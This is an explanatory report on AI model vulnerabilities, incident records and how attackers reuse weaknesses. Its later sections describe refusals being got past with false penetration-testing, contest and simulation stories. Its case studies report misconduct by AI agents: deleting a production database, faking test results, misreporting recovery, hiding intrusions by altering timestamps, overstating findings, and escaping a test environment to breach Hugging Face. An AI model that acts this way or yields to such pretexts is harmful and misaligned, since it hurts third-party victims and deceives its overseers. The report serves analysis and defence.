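# Repeated exploitation of AI model vulnerabilities across industries, and whether failure rates are rising

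## What is a vulnerability in a deployed AI model, and when is it being reused?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable models, which people use through chat services, programming interfaces, or products built by other firms, such as helpdesks, search tools and programs that sort job applications. A model in real use in any of these ways is a deployed model, and whoever runs the product is its operator.

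A model vulnerability is a weakness in the behavior of a model, or of the product around it, that someone can use to cause an outcome the operator did not intend. The best-known, prompt injection, was named in 2022 and still has no complete fix, so attackers have good reason to try known attacks on new products. Whether this means failure rates are rising depends a good deal on what counts as a vulnerability, a repeat and a failure.

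### One stream of text

For example, the developer of a product that scores CVs for recruiters writes standing instructions for the model (the "system prompt"), such as "score whether each CV meets our requirements". A recruiter types a request, and the product fetches the candidates' CVs. The software joins the instructions, request and CVs into one long sequence of tokens, with short markers to show which parts came from the developer, the user and outside sources. The model then computes a likely continuation of the whole sequence.

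Suppose a job candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model receives that text in the same sequence of tokens as the recruiter's request, and may act on it. This example comes from David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. He explains that a language model does not inherently distinguish between data and instructions, and only predicts the next token.

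Prompt injection resembles an older problem, SQL injection, in which a website inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of a command can then get the database to run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the input arrives. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups the two problems together and explains why the same solution doesn't work for prompt injection. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but ordinary language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

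Developers train models to rank their sources, with the system prompt above the user and the user above fetched content. Markers label the source of each passage, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found a case where a model identified text by its style and the markers made almost no difference. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, using identical web text wrapped in different markers so that the classifiers could learn only the trace that a marker leaves. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through the model. The classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being its reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when the markers were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as user text.

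The gardening test is a single case study on one open model, though the paper reports the same pattern in other models. It also reports 1,000 attempts to make an AI system leak a file. The success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where they measured the most.

### Jailbreaks, injections and agents

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The injection is direct when the user types it, and indirect when the instructions are in content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the CV above.

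In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that an indirect injection instead comes from a third party and often harms the user.

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and says people often use the two terms interchangeably. So when two sources give different counts of "prompt injection", the reason may be that only one of them includes jailbreaks.

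An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by reading email, running code or browsing. The model's output selects an action, software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the loop repeats. Each turn can bring in more text from strangers. A planted instruction can do much more harm through an agent, which may send somebody a file, than through a chatbot, which may write a misleading paragraph. David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

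### Target, tool, or neither

Three quite different kinds of event go by the name "AI security incident" or something close to it.

In some cases, the model is the target. Someone attacks the model or the product around it to get at its operator, its users or their data, as with the CV containing hidden text.

In other cases, an attacker uses a model to write malware or plan a break-in, and the victim is a company that may have nothing to do with AI. In *Position*, a proposal for how to report AI security incidents, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) call this "offensive AI usage", distinguish it from "AI security", and show that several public databases include both.

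A model can be both the target of an attack and the tool used to carry it out. Suppose a hacker tells a model that he is an authorised security tester, and the model, which has no way to check, helps him break into a company's network. He has used a false pretext, an untrue story that makes a harmful request look legitimate. NIST classes such attacks as "misuse enablement", in which the attacker aims to get around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use.

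But a good deal of criminal use involves no such trick. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in*, a July 2026 summary of a report by the security firm Check Point, lists four ways in which attackers get hold of AI: they abuse commercial models, they use stolen credentials, they run freely available models on their own machines, or they buy tools built for crime. Someone who runs an open model with its safeguards removed has no need to deceive anybody's deployed model. Someone with stolen credentials exploits a weakness too, but it lies in the victim's account. (LLMjacking is the usual word for running models at a victim's expense in this way.)

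Some failures involve no attacker. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and an agent that made unintended changes to its user's computer and left it unusable. Their framework covers such events alongside prompt injections because it uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which includes any case where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. That breadth makes sense for safety work, but these events are not evidence of repeated exploitation, and they matter here only because many records mix them in with attacks.

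Security teams also limit what they call a vulnerability. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, without the victim clicking on anything. It assesses harmful content separately, without a severity rating, and does not consider the extraction of a system prompt a vulnerability. NVIDIA argues for similar limits in CVE, the public list that gives each disclosed software vulnerability an identifier. CVE policy requires a vulnerability to break a product's security guarantee, so NVIDIA argues that an individual model is usually the wrong scope for an identifier. An AI working group that reported to the CVE Board also stressed that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

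These rules are reasonable for people who have to decide which bugs to fix first, but counts based on them can miss repeated exploitation. A jailbreak that gets fraud advice out of a chatbot could work thousands of times over a period of months and never receive a CVE identifier.

### Why the weakness outlives the fix

Programmers can usually trace a bug in ordinary software to a specific flaw in the code, such as a missing check or a wrong line. Once they fix the flaw and the maker ships an update, that bug is gone from every copy that installs the update.

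Training on examples spreads a model's tendency to refuse requests for help with crimes across a vast number of numerical settings, rather than putting it in one place. Developers do train models on further examples, and OWASP says preventing jailbreaks requires ongoing updates to training. But developers cannot tell by inspecting the model which requests the new training has covered.

NIST gives "mismatched generalization" as one reason gaps remain. A model learns to understand many forms of text that its safety training doesn't cover, such as rare languages, odd encodings and unusual phrasings. The model may understand a request in one of these forms and still not refuse it. Filters have the same problem, and David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

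Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist a planted instruction. It can treat the text as having no authority because it came from a web page, in which case the wording should not matter, or it can match the text to attacks from its training. They think current defences mostly do the latter, and they cite earlier work in which skilled human testers achieved success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests. If they are right, an operator can learn little from a good score on known attacks about how well a model will resist new ones.

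Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no defence inside a model can guarantee that the model's decisions depend only on what outside text means, if the model has three features. Trusted instructions and outside text pass through the same internal representation, nothing separates them that an attacker cannot influence, and the same computation decides whether to refuse or to use a tool. A word starts out with the same representation whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, so the model cannot always recover its source. Any message also has infinitely many equivalent encodings, and finite training cannot cover them all.

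The theorem is about guarantees, which makes it strong but rather narrow. A defence that failed once in a billion attempts would fall short of the standard just as much as one that failed every other time. For the later stages of processing, the authors assume, but do not prove, that trusted and untrusted text overlap inside the model. The result gives a reason to expect that some wording will always get through, but no estimate of how hard that wording is to find.

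It also leaves a way out. A system escapes the theorem if something other than the model decides what the model may do, for instance a fixed rule that no agent reading a stranger's email may send files. Many security engineers now favour this approach, David C among them. It has limits of its own: *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can steer an agent that obeys no planted instruction whatever. (An invoice with the wrong account number would do it.)

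Many firms that deploy models cannot fix the weakness themselves. The most promising training methods teach a model to take instructions from only one reserved channel. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of injection in CV screening, notes that these methods assume the ability to train the model, which a team renting a hosted model lacks. Such a team can add warnings and delimiters to its prompts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these practices as useful but says they do not create a hard security boundary.

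### What counts as reuse

Since fixes tend to cover particular wordings, a definition of reuse that looked only for identical text would miss most of what matters. One that counted every two attacks with similar results would take in nearly everything. The sensible thing to hold constant is the reason why the attack works. Reuse, then, is the exploitation of a weakness that someone has already shown to work, in any of these forms:

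- the same wording, against the same model or another one;
- the same technique in new wording;
- the same flawed component in another product, where the component may be a piece of software or the model itself.

Ordinary security has catalogues that correspond roughly to these levels. As Bieringer and colleagues explain, CVE lists individual vulnerabilities, its companion list CWE describes the general weaknesses behind them, and the ATT&CK knowledge base describes attackers' techniques. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has a related category called "variants", which *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes as similar events that involve the same systems. That definition is too narrow here because it would exclude a trick that moves from one company's product to another's.

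Three invented cases show where the definition bites.

A job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the screening assistant to approve it. Two months later, a borrower hides a different instruction in a loan application, and a bank's assistant recommends the loan. The second attack counts as reuse, even though the wording, industry and goal have changed, because both attacks work by getting a model to follow an instruction in a document it was supposed to assess. The borrower need not have known about the applicant. Records rarely show where an attacker got an idea, so a definition that required copying would rarely be usable.

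A travel agency and a hospital use the same free software library to connect a model to their calendars. The library has a flaw that lets an outsider read the calendar entries, and an attacker exploits it at the agency and then at the hospital. This kind of reuse, through a shared component, is the simplest to fix because one corrected version of the library works for both. If the shared component were the model, neither organization could fix it. NIST notes that a small number of underlying models support a wide range of products, so one model's weaknesses can reach every product built on it.

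Suppose a swindler asks a chatbot to write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, then sends it to people who owe nothing, and another swindler does the same the next day. This is repeated misuse, and the victims' losses are real, but it is not reuse of a model vulnerability, because the model routinely writes such reminders for honest businesses and neither swindler had to get around a safeguard. If the model had first refused both swindlers, and both had then told the same false story to get past the refusal, that would count as reuse.

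### Three meanings of "failure rate"

People who say that AI failures are on the rise may have any of three quantities in mind.

A claim that AI failures are rising can refer to three different measures. The number of reported cases is how many events reach a database, a news report or a company's disclosure in a year. Success per attempt is the share of attacks that work in a defined test. Harm per use is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of use that could have produced them, measured in conversations, agent runs or another unit. Only harm per use is a failure rate in the sense used for aircraft or brakes.

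Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list for the third year in a row, even though recorded incidents remained relatively few. Participants in a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026) said of software flaws in general that more recorded vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk, because risk depends heavily on how exploitable and exposed the flaws are.

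In a hypothetical example, an assistant handles 10 million conversations in its first year. Attackers make 1,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed and do harm, and 10 of those become public. The next year, it handles 20 million conversations. Attackers make 5,000 attempts, of which 250 succeed and do harm, and 50 of those become public. Reported cases rise fivefold, while the success rate per attempt falls from 10% to 5% and harmful events rise from 10 to 12.5 per million conversations. Reports rise partly because a larger share of successful attacks becomes public, one in five instead of one in ten.

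## Who records attacks and failures, and what does each record count?

No government or company keeps a complete record of attacks on AI models. Several public records each cover a part, and they count different things: harmful events, clusters of news stories, software flaws, or attack methods. Adding their totals makes little sense, and comparing them takes care.

The table lists the main records. The mid-2026 totals for the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), and the figures for MIT's tracker come from Krawczyk and colleagues.

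| Record | Who runs it | Where entries come from | What one entry is | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Responsible AI Collaborative | Volunteers submit sources, mostly news articles, and editors review them | A harm or near harm, with any number of reports attached | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | MIT, with the firm Arcola AI | The AIID | An AIID incident with new labels | 1,366 incidents, 5,499 reports (March 2026) |
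| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC, an independent project | Public sources and submissions, which editors select by hand | An incident or controversy involving AI, algorithms or automation | No comparable total |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | News, which language models sort | A cluster of articles about one incident or hazard | 9,218 incidents, 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |
| CVE | CVE Program | Software makers and security researchers | A disclosed flaw in a product | No comparable total |
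| GHSA | GitHub | Open-source developers, researchers and CVE | An advisory about a flaw in a software package | No comparable total |
| OSV | Google | Other vulnerability lists, including GHSA | A flaw in open-source software | No comparable total |
| ATLAS | MITRE, a US non-profit | Research and observed attacks | A method of attacking AI systems | No comparable total |
| hackingincidents.ai | Home page names no operator | Published reports from 240 sources | An attack in which the attackers reportedly used AI | 289 attacks (17 November 2026) |
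| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers at a firm that sells agent security | 17 kinds of public source | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | 487 records (5 September 2026) |

CVE, GHSA and OSV cover software of every kind, ATLAS lists methods, and AIAAIC includes controversies, so their totals would not be very comparable with those of the other records.

### Databases of harmful events

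*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the AIID's entry rules. An incident is an event in which somebody alleges harm or near harm and an AI system played an important part. The practical test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors do not judge whether the allegation is true. They attach later articles, lawsuits and official responses to the existing incident.

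The AIID counts a near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented it. An event counts if a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot's own safeguard shuts it down in time. By the same reasoning, a prompt injection that a product's filter blocks would stay out of the database, so nobody can calculate from the AIID what share of attacks succeed.

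The AIID also depends on a fairly small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had made 84%. Most contributors submit articles that they happen to come across. If a few of the busiest lost interest, the yearly count would probably fall, whatever attackers were doing. (The highest incident number is not a safe guide to the total either, because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.)

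MIT's tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID, so citing both as evidence of a trend counts the same evidence twice. Arcola AI uses a language model to label each incident by cause, type of harm and severity, based on the AIID's reports. According to MIT, the labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but users should treat any pattern as indicative.

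The labels do help show what the AIID contains. The largest category is malicious actors, and the vast majority of incidents in it are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. A typical deepfake scam deceives a person and need not exploit any weakness in a deployed model. Scams of this kind could easily account for a rise in the AIID's total.

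AIAAIC's editors include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find that most policy definitions across the field require harm to have happened, while several others include near misses. The OECD uses separate categories for "incidents", which led to harm, and "hazards", which plausibly could have.

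The OECD's monitor works very differently from the AIID, because software does nearly everything. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that seem to be about the same happening.
2. A small language model discards groups that have nothing to do with AI harm, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
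3. The models also label each article separately, and the most common label decides how the whole group is classified.
4. Another model writes a summary and other details from three of the articles.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether to merge the new entry with any of them.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* measures what newspapers write about AI harm, so its coverage is much wider than the AIID's. Its home page subtitle, "Automated media discourse monitor", seems about right. The OECD does not verify what the articles say. It gives two figures for the monitor's normal output, about 10 new entries a day in one place and 30 in another.

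### Lists of flaws and methods

CVE, GHSA and OSV list disclosed flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. A flaw that attackers use ten thousand times still counts as one entry in a list. The three lists also overlap heavily. A flaw in an open-source library that connects a model to a calendar could have an identifier in all three, so adding up the lists would count it three times.

As the previous section explained, jailbreaks rarely qualify for these lists. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an attempt to fill that gap, but it is very small. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities on its website, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports of concrete cases, only two of them from 2025. One of those two describes a program that judges the mood of a sentence differently depending on which country the sentence mentions, which is a real defect but not much help to someone studying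 attacks.

ATLAS is the AI counterpart of ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' techniques. It gives investigators a shared name for each method, so they can recognise when attacks on a bank and a hospital worked the same way. It doesn't count how often attackers have used each method.

### Threat intelligence

AI developers, security firms and governments publish threat intelligence reports about attackers they have observed. These publishers have evidence that journalists and volunteers cannot get.

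A developer can see what an attacker typed into its model, whether the model refused, and which pretext changed the outcome. Anthropic, for instance, analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators found them. But a developer can see only how its own models are used, so it can't track a banned user who moves to a rival's chatbot or runs an open model on his own machine.

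The number of banned accounts can be higher or lower than the number of attacks, because one hacker can open five accounts or use a single account to attack dozens of companies. The count also depends on how hard the developer looks. Anthropic used its findings from these accounts to improve its detection of high-risk users, so more bans next year could mean more misuse, better detection, or both.

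Security firms see their customers' computers, including malware and stolen files, but usually not the conversation in which a model helped write the malware. They often have to infer AI use from traces, such as the style of comments in the code. AI developers and security firms both decide what to publish, and both have commercial reasons to care how it looks. A developer may want to show that it catches criminals, while a security firm may want to show that crime is common enough for customers to need protection.

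The website hackingincidents.ai, titled *AI Hacking Incidents*, gathers such reports together with press and government accounts. Each entry is one operation, and its compilers grade the evidence that the attackers used AI:

- "Confirmed" (146 entries) means that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, with evidence such as recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model.
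- "Strong" (110) means that a credible firm or agency infers AI use from artifacts such as code that a model appears to have written.
- "Suspected" (33) means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand, or rests on the attacker's own claim.

These grades are useful but narrow. A "confirmed" entry need not involve serious harm or a jailbreak. The January 2024 deepfake video call at the engineering firm Arup is a confirmed entry, and so is a failed attempt to fool an employee of the password company LastPass with a fake voice. Only 119 of the 289 entries name the model. For the other 170, a reader usually can't tell whether anyone got around a deployed model's safeguards or just ran an open model that had none. And 201 entries rest on a single independent publisher, so a mistake by that publisher may go unnoticed.

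### Demonstrated and realised harm

Many of these sources mix attacks that hurt somebody with attacks that researchers have shown to be possible. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It calls harm "realised" only when a real party suffered a consequence. Otherwise the case is "demonstrated", even if the researcher tested the attack on a live product.

Their example of a realised failure comes from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events for software entrepreneurs, was using a coding agent made by Replit. The agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the code, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, it also produced fake test results and wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Nolan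 (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that Lemkin later recovered the data by hand. Nobody had attacked the agent, but a business lost its data for a time.

The registry's authors code an email exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, published the same year, as demonstrated, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

To build the registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, CVE and GHSA advisories, threat intelligence, academic papers and court records. This gave them 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and a verbatim quotation that supported it. They also noted how each case had surfaced:

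| How the case surfaced | Records | Realised |
|---|---:|---:|
| An attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure (someone reports a flaw so that the maker can fix it) | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve realised harm. This percentage does not measure how often agent failures hurt someone, or the risk of deploying an agent.

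The first two rows have a realised share of 89%, and the last two have a share under 2%. This is mostly because of how cases become public. When an agent deletes a file and the user restores it a minute later, hardly anyone writes an article, so the failures that surface are mainly the ones that hurt. Researchers, on the other hand, publish flaws precisely so that companies can fix them before anyone gets hurt. (There are exceptions. One research demonstration counts as realised because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't agreed to it.)

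The 38% is therefore an average of two very different numbers, and it depends on the proportion of each type of record. If researchers published another 285 disclosures and demonstrations next year, again including five realised cases, and nothing else changed, the overall share would fall from 38% to 24% even though no agent had become safer.

Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% were realised. One security research blog, Embrace the Red, was the first source for 75 of those records, none of which was realised. Without those 75 records, the share would be 31%.

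The mix of sources also seems to explain most of the apparent effect of autonomy. Among those 336 records, the realised share is 8% for simple assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems, but researchers' reports make up most of the assistant cases, while many of the autonomous ones come from the field. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% and 45%, respectively. Some of the underlying groups are too small for a precise adjustment.

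The registry also has no count of agent runs, and its authors say plainly that nobody should use it to estimate failure rates.

The registry has other limits. One person assigned the labels, and a second checked them while able to see the first person's answers, which is a weaker test than independent labelling. Of the 184 realised cases, 43 involve physical autonomous machines rather than generative AI. The people who built the registry also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Even so, the registry is the most useful of these records for the present question because of its careful merging and its separation of harm from demonstration. It firmly supports a count of 92 public records, by September 2026, of attacks in the wild that had real consequences. That count is a minimum, and the registry can't show how many more such attacks occurred.

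### One event, several counts

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking an internal cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AIID has one incident for this, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. The OECD's monitor had at least ten entries that covered it, some of them alongside other events:

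- 21 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*
- 25 July: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*
- 26 July: *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*
- 28 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*
- 28 July: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*
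- 31 July: *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*
- 6 August: *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*
- 19 August: *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*
- 27 August: *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face*
- 6 September: *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*

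The monitor's software adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD itself warns that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. This story kept producing news for weeks, first about further victims, then about OpenAI's decision to pause development, then about a new product feature, so it kept producing entries. The four-day limit can't be the whole explanation, because two of the entries have the same date. The step that merges similar entries must have missed some too. (The OECD may have merged some of them since.)

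The Replit deletion is one incident with five reports in the AIID, one record in the Agent Incident Registry, and apparently one entry in the OECD's monitor. It doesn't belong in hackingincidents.ai because there was no attacker. The Arup video call is in hackingincidents.ai, but the Agent Incident Registry's rules exclude deepfakes.

Records that agree on counts may still differ in their details. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) cites "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. The OECD's software writes these details from the first articles when it adds an entry.

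One entry can also cover a vast number of events. OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) is a single entry for the security firm CrowdStrike's annual report on attacks around the world. Similarly, one incident in the AI Incident Database covers a year in which Microsoft reportedly stopped $4 billion in attempted fraud.

Mengesha and colleagues illustrate how large these distortions can be. They searched both databases for 2025 cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for the US, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. The AIID had only 12 matching incidents, but the researchers estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries. The raw count was therefore far too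 high in the OECD's monitor and far too low in the AIID.

Many events never reach any of these records. Suppose a planted instruction gets an insurer's assistant to reveal a customer's medical history. Somebody has to notice, realise that the AI was responsible, and keep some evidence. The evidence then has to reach someone willing to publish it, an editor or software has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases got through each of these six steps, one case in 64 would appear in the database. The true proportions are unknown, and surely differ between a chatbot scandal in California and a little-noticed leak at a small firm that doesn't publish in English.

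Repeated exploitation is particularly hard to count. The AIID's editors group variants under the first reported incident. They may also list a campaign as one incident and some of its individual attacks as separate incidents. Kumar and colleagues give a campaign one record, however many victims it has. Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems includes whether to count repeats of the same failure as one incident or many. If the same attack worked against fifty companies' AI assistants, the Agent Incident Registry might have one record of it, the OECD's monitor might have an entry for each burst of news coverage, and CVE might have one identifier or none.

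## How do attackers talk a model into helping them, and why does the same false story keep working?

Investigators have documented in some detail one way that attackers reuse a weakness, though nobody can say how often attackers reuse weaknesses overall. An attacker asks a model for help with a break-in and claims that it is authorised. He may say he is testing a client's defences, competing in a security contest, running a simulation or auditing a product. These false stories can all work because the model can't check who is asking or why.

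Such claims are believable because plenty of people do this work honestly. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the holes. Many also pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find flaws. In capture-the-flag contests, players practise by breaking into computers that the organisers set up for the purpose.

### Contest players and expert auditors

Attackers linked to China asked Google's model Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised computer system, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. When the attackers said they were taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a type of hacking contest, Gemini gave them information that could help them exploit the system. The attackers appear to have learned from this, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025). They went on to open many of their requests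 with the same story, including requests for help with phishing and with exploiting particular email services.

MuddyWater, an Iranian state-backed group, also ran into refusals from Gemini while developing malware. Its members claimed to be students finishing a university project, or authors writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google does not say how often this worked. The group also made the mistake of giving Gemini a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

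By May 2026, Google was saying that attackers often used expert personas. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives the example of a group Google calls UNC2814, which told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while looking for flaws in TP-Link router software and in programs that use a particular file-transfer protocol. This is weaker evidence than the contest case because Google does not mention the persona overcoming a refusal. Honest users also assign roles to models, often just to get better answers.

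### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, which the company detected in mid-September 2025, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

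The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They also built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and assigned them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the agents did not see the wider plan.

A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. In Anthropic's example, this took one to four hours. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. After that, Claude broke in, collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

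That figure describes who did the work, but it is weak evidence of what the group could have achieved without Claude. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

Outsiders could not check much of this. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it lacked technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that others could look for. The next big case was much better documented.

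### Nine Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies, using Claude Code as the main assistant. The Israeli firm Gambit Security investigated the case. According to Check Point Research, investigators recovered 1,088 prompts from the attacker's servers, which led the AI to carry out 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

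The attacker presented the requests as legitimate bug-bounty work, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026). Claude repeatedly questioned this and asked for proof of authorisation, according to a later Check Point study reported in The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input*.

The attacker then stopped arguing and set up the project so that every new session began with reference material on penetration testing. Later sessions started with that framing, so he did not have to persuade Claude again. After one successful break-in, Claude took steps nobody had asked for, such as altering timestamps in a way that hid the intrusion.

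Claude generated and ran about three-quarters of the commands on the compromised computers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data, and the attacker used its output to give Claude new tasks. The data included tax, vehicle, patient and electoral records.

Accounts differ on the scale of the breach. Expert Insights reports 195 million citizen records, while The Straits Times reports 400 million records, which may be a broader count. An early report by Paganini (2026), *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, listed ten agencies and a financial institution. The misuse itself is better established. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* cites an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

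### Two ransomware cases

The ransomware gang Aur0ra, also spelled Aurora, breaks into organisations, encrypts their files and demands payment. It accidentally left a server open to the internet, and Gambit found 28 chat sessions on it between the hackers and an agent made by Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The chats ran from 8 April to 21 May 2026. Reuters journalist Raphael Satter reports that the hackers told the agent the hacking was part of a simulation, and that it carried out hundreds of malicious operations. The agent refused a handful of times, but the hackers almost always got past the refusals by restarting the conversation and stressing that it was all a test. The agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is a test environment, so it is legal."

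Reuters identified six victims from the chats:

- a Belgian maker of cleaning products
- a German manufacturer of garage doors
- an Italian manufacturer
- an Argentine pharmaceutical distributor
- a Scottish agency that certifies helicopter landing sites
- a title insurance company in Louisiana.

The security firm CloudSEK (2026) analysed the exposed server separately and found more than twenty compromised organisations in nine countries, most commonly in manufacturing. It describes a hacker who took whatever access was available rather than pursuing one industry.

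It's unclear how much the agent helped. Gambit's director of threat intelligence told Reuters that it probably made the hackers 30 to 50% faster, but Reuters could not independently establish its contribution. The hackers already had passwords or another way into the victims' networks when they turned to the agent, and most of its commands failed at the first attempt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. They also had ordinary tools. On the server, CloudSEK found attack code for at least a dozen software flaws, most of it copied unchanged from public sources.

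In late June 2026, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, during break-ins at six organisations. Gambit also linked the operator to two earlier compromises. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* lists an Australian energy utility among the victims, along with companies in finance, food services, manufacturing, IT, property management and distribution.

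During one of these break-ins, Claude stopped because it recognised a live system belonging to an organisation that, as far as Claude could tell, had not authorised the work. When the operator opened a new session, claimed to have permission to test the target, and repeated the request, Claude complied.

At another victim, Claude ranked the databases by importance and later copied a stolen database to the operator's machine. At the Australian utility, it failed to change the firewall's settings in the normal way and then uploaded an edited configuration, after which the firewall became unreachable.

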